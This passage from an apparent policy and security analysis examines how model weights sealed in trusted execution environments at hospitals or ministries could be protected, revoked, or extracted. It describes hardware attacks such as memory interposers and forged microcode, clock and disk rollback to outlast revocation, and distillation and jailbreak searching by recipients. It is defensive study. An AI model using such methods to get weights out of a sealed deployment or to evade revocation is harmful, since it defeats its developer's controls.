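The risk also varies by recipient. Suppose 199 hospitals each pose a 0.01% risk, and the 200th customer, a front for a rival developer, poses a 50% risk. The overall risk is about 51%, but it would be about 2% without the front company. In a case like this, finding and excluding the one dangerous customer reduces the risk far more than supplying fewer hospitals.

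### Would supervision or a tamper-responding case help?

Supervising the machine would make these attacks much harder. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal in which organisations vouch for particular machines, notes that nobody can fit an interposer without physical access to the machine. The hospital could put its server in a third company's data centre, where its own staff could not open the case. But it would then give up having the server in its own building, which was part of the appeal.

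The developer could instead install a locked cage and cameras at the hospital. The supervision would have to be continuous, because someone can install the DDRop device within minutes and run the rest of the attack through software. It would also have to start before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer in transit and that a government could compel access. A guard paid by the hospital would offer little protection against the hospital's management.

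A tamper-responding enclosure would work without a guard. Some hardware security modules erase their keys when sensors detect someone opening or drilling into the case. A similar case around the whole server could wipe the CVM's memory before anyone reached the memory slots.

A GPU server is much harder to enclose than a small module because it needs airflow or liquid cooling, thick power cables and occasional repairs. A false alarm would leave the hospital's staff without the model until the developer had inspected the machine. A recipient could also buy a second unit to practise on, although the recipient would have to learn to disable the sensors on the real one without setting them off.

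An enclosure would also fail to protect the model if the broker accepted any genuine Intel processor. The recipient could leave the sealed server alone, buy an ordinary one, extract its attestation key and use that to request the model's key. To prevent this, the developer would have to record which processor is inside each enclosure and refuse all others.

### Would proof of location help?

Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often confuse proof of what software a machine is running with proof of who has custody of it.

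Intel suggests that owners use their platform certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a machine is in a secure cloud and others that approve individual processors. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and kept a list of known, trusted ones.

Proof of the server's location helps if someone the developer trusts guards that location. Proof that the server is in the hospital's basement adds little protection, because the hospital's own staff can open the case there. It would stop a recipient from secretly moving the server to a better-equipped laboratory, but the equipment for these attacks is small enough to bring to the server.

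Approving individual processors is more useful because it blocks forged reports that rely on keys from other chips, including keys bought from another thief. The developer could record each processor's identity before delivery and look for suspicious use, such as two servers requesting the model's key under the same identity. Someone who attacked the approved processor itself could still pass the check.

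### Would stronger memory encryption help?

Better encryption would address the cause by making the ciphertext change even when the data doesn't, and by letting the processor detect altered or outdated data. Intel's original SGX had stronger protection of this kind on home computers, but only for a few hundred megabytes. Servers have to protect up to terabytes, and protecting that much memory this way would slow them and raise their cost.

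Some current Intel processors offer a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would also limit DDRop's interference with other CVMs, but would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own CVM. A recipient controls both the server and the CVMs on it, so they could still forge a measurement, which is the attack that matters most for a sealed model.

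In the meantime, software can reduce the leak by adding changing values to sensitive data, so that the ciphertext repeats less often. TEE.fail recommends this but expects it to have a high overhead. The developer could use it for the small part of the CVM's software that handles the model's key. It wouldn't protect Intel's attestation enclave, which the developer can't rewrite, and it wouldn't stop DDRop, which doesn't depend on repeated ciphertext.

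For a full repair, recipients would have to buy new processors. Even then, the weights would probably remain in plaintext in the GPU's memory.

### Choosing recipients

Until such hardware exists, choosing recipients carefully is probably the most useful defence. It can reduce both p and N, and the developer can start doing it immediately. A hospital with a long record, a signed contract and patients to look after has much to lose from stealing a model. A new company with unknown owners, no clear use for the model and an unusual interest in offline operation deserves more suspicion.

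Contracts can allow inspections and set penalties, but they work only if the developer finds out that the weights were stolen. Honest customers can also employ dishonest administrators. Supplying only a handful of well-guarded organisations is much less risky than shipping the same weights to anyone with a suitable server, but the developer would give up most of its possible sales.

### Whom the seal may still stop

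RAND's study of model weight security sorts attackers into five categories by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. Owning the server is a separate advantage. The assessments in the right-hand column apply to recipients with physical access and are judgements based on the published attacks, not RAND's findings.

| RAND's category | Possible recipient | How well the seal would hold |
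|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | A curious employee who copies the model file | Well, unless physical attacks become easy to repeat |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | An administrator or hired hacker hoping to sell the model | Well against ordinary copying, but uncertain against someone with hardware skills |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | A gang that buys through a front company | Poorly, since it can hire specialists and buy servers to practise on |
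| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence agency posing as a customer | Very poorly |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A state that badly wants this particular model | A developer should assume that it fails |

Chuang and colleagues used low-cost equipment, but they are experienced researchers and their attack required a detailed understanding of the processor, so their result doesn't mean that any hobbyist could steal a frontier model today. No published attack has extracted a working copy of a sealed frontier model from a recipient's server. But each team that releases working code reduces the skill the next attacker needs, so the situation described in the top rows of the table is likely to get worse over time.

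The seal is more useful against outsiders. A criminal gang that breaks into the hospital's network from abroad can copy the encrypted file but can't attach hardware to the server's memory. To decrypt the file, it would need either an unpatched software flaw or an attestation key from another machine and a key broker that accepts it. A developer can prevent the second attack by releasing keys only to registered processors, but it can do little about a hospital that attacks its own processors.

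## What must the developer, the hardware vendor and the recipient trust each other to do?

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that confidential computing "minimizes who must be trusted". NVIDIA describes three parties that can't trust one another: the model's owner, the data's owner, and whoever runs the servers. The hospital both owns the data and runs the servers. NVIDIA's list omits the hardware vendor, but the developer and the hospital need little trust in each other only because both trust the companies that made the chips.

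### What the developer asks of the hardware vendor

The developer must trust the vendor to build secure chips, guard its signing keys, refuse to misuse them even if a government demands it, and report flaws promptly.

Some of the vendor's keys certify that an attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. A thief with one of these could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and every key broker that trusted the vendor would accept its reports. Other keys sign the firmware and microcode that control how a genuine chip behaves, so a thief could use one to sign code that undermines the chip's protection of the model. The developer cannot inspect how the vendor stores any of these keys.

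A developer can also let the vendor check attestation reports. Unmitigated Risk argues for an independent verifier, because a customer whose cloud company both runs the TEE and checks its attestation is still trusting that company. Intel's Trust Authority solves this problem for cloud customers, but a developer that uses it to check an Intel processor is still relying on Intel. A developer that runs its own verifier doesn't need the service but still needs Intel's root certificate.

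### How one AMD error undermined everything above it

In September 2024, a Google team told AMD that an attacker could make its processors accept fake microcode. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in how the processors checked AMD's signature on each update.

A signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD computed the hash for its microcode updates with CMAC, a function designed for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make a different file with the same hash. Every AMD processor needed the key to check updates, so a key taken from one chip would defeat the check on every chip that shared it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's finding that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a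 US government standard, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4.

AMD says that an attacker with administrator privileges could use the flaw to load malicious microcode and break both the secrecy and the integrity of a CVM. The hospital's administrators have those privileges, so they could expose the weights even if the developer's image, the key broker and the GPU all worked perfectly. Google's harmless public demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time and marked the result as invalid, so that correctly written software would ignore it.

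The disclosure shows how much a developer depends on the vendor for information. AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December 2024, and Google published its advisory on 3 February 2025, 131 days after its first report. But the fix had become public by 21 January, when ASUS mentioned it in its notes for a motherboard update. In an exchange quoted by Solar Designer, Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers who found the flaw, then complained that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with". Attackers could therefore learn of the flaw almost two weeks before developers had any official notice.

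The first notice, Google's advisory, was also incomplete. It covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD did not add Zen 5 until 7 April. A developer that had moved its customers to Zen 5 servers in February to avoid the flaw would have wrongly believed for two months that they were protected.

AMD's fix appears in the attestation report, so a key broker can refuse servers that lack it. But according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the complete fix requires a BIOS upgrade from the machine's manufacturer, so the hospital also depends on that company. Software suppliers couldn't have caught the error for AMD. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has little or no visibility into code that vendors supply only in finished form.

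AMD's bulletin disclaims liability for the use of its hardware and refers buyers to their purchase terms. In a sealed deployment, the hospital is the buyer, so the developer may have no contract with AMD, even though a hardware flaw would expose the developer's model.

### Why the developer usually has to trust two chip makers

The processor in the hospital's server comes from Intel or AMD, and the GPU comes from NVIDIA. The weights pass through both, so a serious flaw in either chip can expose the model. If each chip had a 5% chance of an undiscovered flaw like this, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%.

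A small model can run entirely on the processor, so its developer doesn't have to trust a separate GPU maker. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA makes both the processors and the GPUs, so the developer would have one fewer company to trust. But if NVIDIA's keys leaked, there would be no second company's chips that might still protect the model.

### What the vendor can't control after the sale

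The hardware vendor certifies a chip during manufacturing, and key brokers rely on that certificate for years while the chip sits in the recipient's building. The vendor has to trust the recipient to install updates and the developer to act on the vendor's warnings.

Li and colleagues used a cloud server that reported its Intel TDX protections as out of date. A strict policy would have rejected that status, so they set their policy to accept it in order to run the experiments, and recorded the strict policy's refusals separately. That is reasonable for research, but a developer that did the same for a paying customer would be repeating CyberLink's mistake with Blu-ray keys.

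NVIDIA checks some hardware after delivery, but for export control. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the company told the press in November 2026 it would continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that products were where they were permitted to be. An inspector confirming a server's location could easily miss a small circuit board under one of its memory modules.

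### What the recipient asks of the developer

The hospital runs software on its network that it can't inspect. NVIDIA warns that a model owner's software may contain malicious code, try to gain extra privileges or attack the host. The protection that stops the hospital's administrators from copying the weights also stops them from scanning the CVM for malware. They can still put the server on a separate network from the systems that run the wards.

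The hospital also relies on the developer to supply the model it paid for. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services and treated the provider as a possible adversary who might substitute a different model or misreport usage. The review found that customers couldn't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against the provider without its help.

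Sealing can give the hospital some of that help. If the approved measurements cover the weights as well as the software, the developer can't quietly switch to a cheaper model, as it could with an API. Li and colleagues point out that the approved identity must also include the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the generation settings, because changing either can change the answers.

But fixing the model's identity doesn't show what it will do. A model trained to favour one company's drugs would pass every check, because its weights would match the approved hash.

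The developer could also withhold the key, or go out of business and shut down the key broker, so a hospital that depends on the model needs another way to get its summaries written. The developer has to trust the hospital not to attack the hardware.

A flaw like AMD's threatens the developer more than the hospital, whose own administrators can already read its records. The hospital therefore has little reason to rush a disruptive update unless the developer makes it a condition of getting the key.

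### The key broker's operator as a fourth party

If an outside company runs the key broker, the developer trusts it to release keys only under the agreed policy, and the hospital trusts it to stay online. The operator could give the key to the wrong server by mistake, under pressure or for money, and the hardware would not prevent this. A developer could split the key between two operators so that neither could release it alone, but then an outage at either would stop the model from starting.

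One hospital and one developer may not need a fourth party, such as a separate key service. In Li and colleagues' system, the client and the owner of the private weights each check the CVM and send their secrets to it directly. They contrast this with SeSeMI, which is designed for cloud services that assign servers automatically. SeSeMI's users can't reach a particular server in advance, so a key service has to act for them.

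### A dispute over inspection

Suppose the hospital's security officer asks to read the serving software before the model receives any patient records. The developer refuses because it fears the code would help someone copy the model.

The fear is partly justified. The serving code doesn't contain the weights, but it could reveal the model's architecture, the techniques that make it fast, and the rules in its safety filters. Someone searching the code for leaks might also find a bug that could be used to steal the weights.

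The two sides could reduce the conflict if the developer published a generic loader for the hospital to inspect and put the architecture details in the encrypted file with the weights. The loader must treat that file purely as data, because some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens them, and the hospital could not inspect that code.

The developer and the hospital could then choose among several safeguards:

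| Safeguard | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Whether the finished program matches the source code | Whether the source code is safe |
| Public software log | Whether the developer has secretly given this hospital a different version | Whether anyone has examined the version in the log |
| Outside audit | Whether a specialist can find leaks in code that the developer won't publish | Later versions, and anything the auditor missed |
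| Network exits controlled by the hospital | Where the software can send data | Data hidden in permitted traffic |
| Dual approval | Whether either side can change the software alone | What to do when they disagree about an update |

The network exits are the best place to start, because the hospital can control them without trusting the developer or seeing its code. It can block every connection except the one to the key broker, and limit how much data that one carries. If the limit were 100 kilobytes per start and the server started once a month, dishonest software could send out at most 1.2 megabytes a year. That is about 600 short patient notes of 2 kilobytes each, or several times as many if the software compressed them. This would still be a serious breach, but the software couldn't copy the hospital's whole archive.

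Someone has to examine the code to address the remaining risk. The developer could let an outside auditor read the filters under a confidentiality agreement. An audit applies only to the version the auditor saw, so the auditor should sign that version's measurement, and the hospital should accept only that measurement.

According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute to a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Apple also released a virtual research environment in which outsiders can test its claims. A developer of sealed models could publish only the measurements, which would tell competitors almost nothing about the model. The hospital could then confirm that it had the same version as everyone else, but it would still need an auditor to judge whether that version was safe.

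Li and colleagues tested dual approval on Intel TDX hardware, using a public language model with a small private addition. The client sends its text, and the owner sends the key to the private weights, only after each has verified the same confidential virtual machine (CVM). In the tests, the system detected altered software and start-up settings before either side released its secret. In all 400 test conversations, its answers matched those of the same model run directly in the CVM. It took about 0.9% longer. The design assumes that TDX works and that both sides trust the build process and the operating system. It does not cover side-channel attacks.

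In the hospital, a gateway could withhold patient records until the CVM's measurement appeared on the hospital's list, and the developer could withhold the key until the measurement appeared on the developer's list. Neither could then introduce new software without the other's approval. But if the developer withdrew an old version because of a security flaw before the hospital had finished reviewing the new one, no version would have both approvals and the model would stop. The contract should specify how quickly the hospital must review an urgent fix and what its staff will use in the meantime.

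A signed record could help if the parties later disagree about what ran. OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, an open format for evidence of which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. TRACE's founding collaborators include AMD, Intel and Microsoft. Such a record might show that the approved filter was running on a particular day, but it can't include events the software never recorded. Someone with a stolen attestation key could probably sign a false record.

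None of these safeguards would reveal that the model favoured one company's drugs. The hospital would have to test the model on real cases, and could still miss a bias that appeared only in rare ones.

### What governments could demand

A government with authority over the vendor could order it to certify a false attestation key, sign malicious firmware or keep quiet about a flaw. The government could also order the developer to refuse keys to a country's hospitals, or to approve an image that copied their records. Technical safeguards offer little protection against an order to the company whose signature they rely on. Countries differ in how far their laws allow such orders, and no government is publicly known to have forced a chip maker to certify a false attestation key.

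The United States already uses its authority over chip makers to control where chips go. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, a rule released in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries, with an exception for some American companies. Three early customers for on-premises Gemini were Singaporean government agencies. A similar customer could have the developer's agreement and still need the US government's permission to get a server.

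Congress may go further and require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, was set to join an annual defence bill. Sealed models depend on the GPU's ability to prove its identity cryptographically, and so does one tracking method, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

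The Act would provide only for locating chips, not disabling them. But Bill Foster, one of its House sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A hospital abroad would then need continuing consent from both the US government and the developer.

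*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had questioned NVIDIA about its H20 chips because of claims that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. The quoted report gives no technical evidence for the accusation, but an outside government can't fully check the denial either, because much of the GPU's firmware is closed.

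NVIDIA's terms have also changed. In December 2025, NVIDIA described its monitoring software for GPU fleets as opt-in. A year later, it said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The providers must use it to verify the location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA announced this software openly, so it doesn't contradict the company's denial, and the requirement doesn't apply to hospitals. But a foreign health ministry could reasonably worry that its own terms might change after it bought the servers.

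A foreign government might therefore reject a sealed American model even if it trusted the developer completely. With open weights, it could keep running the model on chips it already had, whatever the developer or the US government later decided.

### Is it reasonable to rely so heavily on the vendors?

The best argument for relying on hardware vendors is that developers already do. Developers' own data centres run on chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, and a dishonest vendor could try to steal the weights there. Vendors would also risk large businesses by cheating, and outside researchers regularly examine their products. After Google reported the microcode flaw, AMD fixed it and gave developers a way to check for the fix. Adding more companies to the scheme could also add more ways for it to fail.

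This argument supports trusting the vendors' honesty more than their competence. In a developer's own data centre, an attacker needed administrator access to exploit the AMD flaw, and the developer chose who had that access. In a sealed deployment, the recipient's administrators have it from the start, so a flaw that was one risk among many in the developer's data centre could be enough on its own to expose the model.

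NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a good case against concentrated control, arguing that built-in kill switches create a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. A similar objection applies to the keys that certify attestation. They can't switch off a GPU or read its memory, but if one leaked, the thief could impersonate genuine hardware to every developer that relied on that key.

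Relying on the vendors is easier to justify for a commercial model that will soon be outdated than for one whose theft could cause lasting harm. A developer can reduce the damage from a vendor's mistake by releasing keys only to registered processors, which would keep out a falsely certified chip, and by asking the vendor for the same early warning of flaws that server manufacturers receive. Manufacturers of AMD servers had the microcode fix about five weeks before the flaw became public. With the same warning, a developer would have had time to stop releasing keys to unpatched servers.

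## Can a sealed model be made to expire or be revoked?

A developer can make a sealed model stop working if the weights have never left the TEE and the model needs regular permission to keep running. This requirement is hard to enforce because the recipient controls the server's network connection, clock and disks.

### Four kinds of revocation

If the hospital stops paying or breaks its contract, the developer may want to do any of these things:

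| Action | How it works | Can a TEE enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new key | The key broker withholds the key, so the model can't load at its next start | The broker does this, and the TEE keeps the hospital from having saved the old key |
| End a running session | The measured software stops the model and clears its memory | Yes, if the software can reliably tell that its permission has run out |
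| Disable a stored copy | The developer destroys every copy of the key that opens the file | Only by keeping the key off the hospital's disks |
| Recall extracted plaintext | No method exists | No |

The easiest way to revoke a sealed model is to refuse to release its decryption key. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require that once the model provider disables a key, decryption fails the next time the model starts. None of the tests checks that a model already running will stop. A hospital with backup power that installs no software updates might keep one confidential virtual machine (CVM) running for months.

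The hospital can block an order to shut down, so the serving software has to stop unless it keeps receiving permission. When it stops, it must erase the key and also clear the weights from its own memory and the GPU's, because the CVM has already decrypted them.

The developer cannot delete the encrypted file from the hospital's disk. But if it encrypted each recipient's copy with a different key, it can destroy the hospital's key, making that file useless without affecting other customers.

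### Why the clock and the disk matter

The developer can write an expiry date into the serving software, but a virtual machine normally gets the date from its host, which the hospital's administrators run. If they set the host's date back a week, they can use the model for an extra week.

The software could instead count the days it has run and save the total to disk, encrypted and signed. The hospital can't forge the total, but it can copy the disk on the first day and restore that copy on the seventh. The software will accept the old total because its signature is still valid. This is called a rollback attack, and it also works against a limit on the number of queries.

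Matetic's 2017 talk on *ROTE*, a system for preventing rollback, gives a banking example. An account protected by SGX starts with a balance of 300 and pays out 100 and then 200. The attacker then restarts the application with an older saved balance and makes it pay out another 100, bringing the total to 400.

### What happened to SGX's clock and counters

Intel once offered SGX programs protection against both tricks. According to an Intel white paper, a trusted clock enforced time limits on offline machines, and a monotonic counter, which can only go up, protected stored data from replay. An enclave could raise the counter at every save and write the new value into the file. After a restart, it would reject any file whose value is lower than the counter's.

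An expiring model needs almost exactly these services, but the hospital's server can't use them. Intel says enclaves on server hardware lack the component that provides them. Intel also removed the services from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit, and kept the counters only in the Windows version.

As replacements, Intel points to the remote time source that some cloud companies use and the counters that others keep in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip usually found on the motherboard. In Intel's instructions, the enclave gets the time through an ordinary program outside it. The hospital would control that program, so a sealed model should accept only an answer that the time source has signed and that contains a nonce the CVM has just chosen. If the model relies on a TPM counter, the developer would also have to register that particular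 TPM, or the hospital could substitute another.

### What TDX, SEV-SNP and GPUs provide

TDX gives a CVM a tick counter that the hypervisor can't adjust, and AMD offers a similar feature for SEV-SNP called Secure TSC. With either, software in the CVM can measure how long it has been running. The counter doesn't give the date, and a CVM started later can't read the earlier count. Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP appears to include a monotonic counter that survives a restart. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have documented a clock or lasting counter on its GPUs that a sealed model could use.

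A CVM's working memory is harder to roll back than a disk, but a physical attack might do it. DDRop leaves old data in memory by dropping writes, so the hardware's owner might use it to stop a CVM from recording that its permission had ended. Anyone who could do that could also use DDRop to copy the weights, which would be more useful to them.

### Counters on several machines

The server needs outside help with anything that has to outlast a restart. According to the abstract of *ROTE*, a single machine can't efficiently prevent rollback, but several processors can assist each other. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues therefore store each enclave's counter across a group of machines. When an enclave saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the others. After a restart, it gets the latest value from them and rejects an older file, so rewinding one machine doesn't work while the others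 still hold the higher number.

If the hospital owned every machine in the group, however, it could rewind them all together. So enough of the counters must be somewhere the hospital can't reset them, such as the developer's premises.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how a service's clients can detect a rollback without a trusted counter by jointly keeping track of the service's history. But a sealed model's clients are the hospital's own staff, who would have little reason to report a rollback that kept their model running, so the developer would have to take part as a client.

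*CRISP* (2024), which describes a storage system that can use ROTE's counters, notes that checking with a trusted remote party has made earlier systems much slower. The delay would be a problem for a database that saves its state constantly, but it hardly matters for an authorization that needs only one update a day, when the developer renews it.

### A seven-day authorization

A connected server can avoid most of these problems by saving nothing that the hospital could usefully rewind. Suppose the CVM keeps the key only in memory and gets it from the developer's broker at every start. Each authorization lasts seven days:

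1. The CVM sends the broker a new nonce and notes its tick count.
2. The broker checks the CVM's attestation report and returns a signed permission containing the nonce.
3. The software counts seven days from when it sent the request. If it counted from the reply's arrival, the hospital could hold the reply back for five days and gain five days of use.
4. On day five, the CVM asks for another seven days.
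5. If the authorization runs out first, the software stops answering and clears the key and the weights from memory.

The table compares this with a simpler design that checks an expiry date against the host's clock and saves the key on disk. The first authorization starts on day zero.

| Event | Expiry date and saved key | Nonce, tick counter and no saved key |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM renews normally on day five | Runs until day 12 | Runs until day 12 |
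| The hospital cuts the network on day one | Stops on day seven | Stops on day seven |
| The hospital sets the clock back five days on day six | Runs until day 12, or longer if the hospital repeats the trick | Stops on day seven |
| The hospital restores a disk snapshot from day zero | Brings back the saved key and erases any record of use | The new CVM has no key and must ask the broker |
| The developer revokes access on day two | Can run until day seven, even after a restart | Can run until day seven, but not after a restart |

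In the revocation case, the developer can also send a signed order to stop. The order stops the model on day two if the hospital lets it through, but a hospital that blocks it can keep using the model for another five days, as long as the CVM doesn't crash.

If the CVM renewed every day instead of on day five, an honest hospital whose network failed would have at least six days to repair it, instead of possibly only two. But if the CVM had renewed on day two, just before the revocation, a dishonest hospital could disconnect the server and run the model until day nine. That is one full authorization period, the most a revoked recipient can gain.

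### How short should the period be?

A shorter period limits that extra use but leaves less time to repair a broken connection. Suppose, for example, that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, so longer outages are rarer, and that the CVM renews so often that it has almost a full period left when an outage begins.

| Authorization period | Longest use after revocation | Chance that an outage stops the model |
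|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 96% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 37% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0.09% |
| 30 days | 30 days | Close to zero |

Seven days looks like a good compromise for the hospital under these assumptions, but they understate the risk of long outages. Ransomware can keep a hospital's network offline for weeks, and if the developer goes bankrupt, its broker may never come back online.

With one-hour authorizations, a fault that took the developer's broker offline for an afternoon would stop the model at every hospital. The developer could reduce this risk by running brokers in several places, but each one would be another system that could release keys by mistake.

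### What the Weight Custody Manifest and NVIDIA require

The Weight Custody Manifest includes a rule much like the seven-day example. In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique says the protected software must renew its authorization within a period set in its configuration. If the authorization lapses, the software must stop serving and wipe the key it holds.

Siddique leaves two difficult tasks to whoever deploys the system: supplying a suitable time source and connecting the renewal rule to the program that answers requests. He warns that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. A developer should test what remains in CVM and GPU memory after a lapse.

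Pogorelec reports that the developer can also withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. If a hospital blocks messages, the withdrawal would presumably take effect at the next missed renewal, so the length of the renewal period also determines how quickly access ends.

NVIDIA's published procedures focus on key release. If the key service is down, a server that needs a key must fail with a clear error. In an emergency, the developer's side can stop all key release. NVIDIA requires a record of who did this, why, what it affected and how recovery can be approved. A hospital should want its contract to require that record too, because it would give the hospital something specific to challenge.

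NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* also describes a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies. The hospital's administrators can relaunch or replace a failed CVM, but the procedure doesn't give them a key or let them bypass the developer's restrictions.

During a broker outage, the hospital's staff should therefore keep a working CVM running. Under NVIDIA's procedures, it could continue until it was shut down or failed, but under the manifest's rule it would stop when its authorization lapsed. The developer can end a running session only if the hospital depends on regular contact to keep it going.

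### Connected and air-gapped sites

If an air-gapped ministry stores the key on site, the developer can no longer simply refuse to release it.

Login tokens have a similar problem. If services can validate a token without checking a central service, it can't always be revoked across the whole system, according to US government guidance described in Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

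A sealed model can expire by accident if its attestation data goes out of date. NVIDIA tells air-gapped sites to store its GPU reference values in advance, and its Trust Outpost software caches them locally along with certificate-status data. Local GPU checks still need fresh data, which the local verifier in Intel's Trust Authority gets from NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires expired data to cause a failure, so a ministry that never refreshed its cache would eventually be unable to restart the model.

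But an air-gapped verifier needs a clock too. If it runs on an ordinary server, the ministry can set the clock back and make expired data look current. It could also make a revoked key work again by restoring a backup of the key service from before the revocation. To prevent this, the developer could number each version of its policy and store the latest number in a counter that the ministry can't reset. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), an internet document on firmware updates, lists both a sequence number and an expiry time among the information an update can carry.

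Staff could also renew a running CVM without a network. Each month, they would carry its nonce out on a storage device and bring back the developer's signed permission. For restarts, the developer could supply a hardware security module with its own battery-powered clock and counter. The ministry would keep the device in its building but could reset it only by defeating its tamper protection.

| | Connected site | Air-gapped site |
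|---|---|---|
| Where the key comes from | The developer's broker | A protected device on site, or a courier |
| Realistic authorization period | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| What the recipient might try to reset | The CVM's clock and disks | Also the verifier's clock and the key service's records |
| Likely cause of an accidental outage | A network or broker failure | A late delivery or expired attestation data |

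Some ordinary products allow longer periods offline. Cloudflare's *Hardware-backed registration* describes a certificate tied to a computer's security chip that lasts 90 days, after which a device that has stayed offline must register again. Google's planned service for European partners would allow up to 12 months without contact. If Google could withdraw Gemini from such a partner only by waiting for that period to end, a revocation might not take effect for a year.

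### What if a hospital or ministry depends on the model?

The hospital may have bought servers and reorganised its work around a model that another company can switch off. It would own the hardware but depend on that company nearly as much as an API customer does. *Build for the Off Switch*, a commentary on AI infrastructure, gives an example of how API customers can lose access to a model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users after a US government directive about access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

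A seven-day authorization would at least give the hospital some warning if the software displayed the time left. The developer could add a grace period after a missed renewal, as in *Lease Cap*, a small independent specification for digital permissions from Sirraya Labs. But the software can't distinguish a network failure from a deliberate disconnection by the hospital. Three days' grace after a seven-day authorization therefore amounts to a ten-day authorization with an alarm on day seven. The alarm is still useful because it gives staff time to fix the connection or prepare to work without the model.

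Escrow would protect the hospital if the developer went out of business. An outside company would hold the key and take over renewals under conditions agreed in advance. The escrow company should release the key only to an approved TEE, so that the hospital could keep using the model without getting the weights. Someone would also have to maintain the software. If researchers found a serious processor flaw after the developer had closed, the escrow company would have to approve a repaired image itself, let the hospital run a vulnerable one, or switch the model off.

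A foreign ministry might insist on an escrow company in its own country, so that another government couldn't order both the developer and the escrow company to refuse renewal. The developer would then be less sure that a revocation was final, because the ministry's government could order the escrow company to keep granting renewals.

The contract can also limit the developer's power to revoke the model. It could allow revocation for proven tampering but require 60 days' notice over an unpaid bill, and send disputes to an outside arbitrator. The hospital can keep spare servers ready, but they can't run the model without a key, so the contract has to cover key renewals explicitly.

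To give the hospital stronger protection, the developer could issue a 90-day authorization that it couldn't cancel while the CVM was running. The hospital wouldn't have to rely on a promise not to cancel, though it would still need a guarantee that it would get a new key after a restart. But the developer couldn't act quickly if it caught the hospital misusing the model. That could be acceptable for software that summarises patient records, but not for a model sealed because of its dangerous abilities.

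The hospital would be safest keeping another way to do the work. *Build for the Off Switch* recommends maintaining fallbacks, including open-weight models. The hospital could keep one on the same server and test it every few months on real summaries. Its answers might be worse than the sealed model's, but no outside company could withdraw it.

### When the weights have already left

Every form of revocation depends on a key that the developer can withhold or on a TEE that still runs the developer's software. Extracted weights can run without either. If a recipient copied the weights before the developer revoked the model, the revocation would stop only the sealed version.

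A recipient with a readable copy of the model could let its authorization lapse and stop paying, and it would look to the developer like a customer that no longer wanted the model.

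## What can a recipient extract or misuse without seeing the weights?

A recipient can query a sealed model continuously and keep every answer without tampering with the hardware. The recipient could train a copy on those answers (distillation) or search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. API customers can try both, but the developer sees their queries and can block them.

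### What the developer can no longer see

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, similar to what any hospital might send. The pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

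A sealed model sends its developer none of this evidence, and the developer also loses most of its ways to respond:

| What the developer can do | On its own API | With a sealed model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | Within hours | When the recipient's authorization runs out |
| Compare customers | Staff can link accounts by prompts, payments and timing | Only if recipients let the software send reports |
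| Review conversations | Staff can read the ones a filter flags | Only if the recipient agrees |
| Change a filter | The developer updates its own servers | The recipient has to start a newly approved image |

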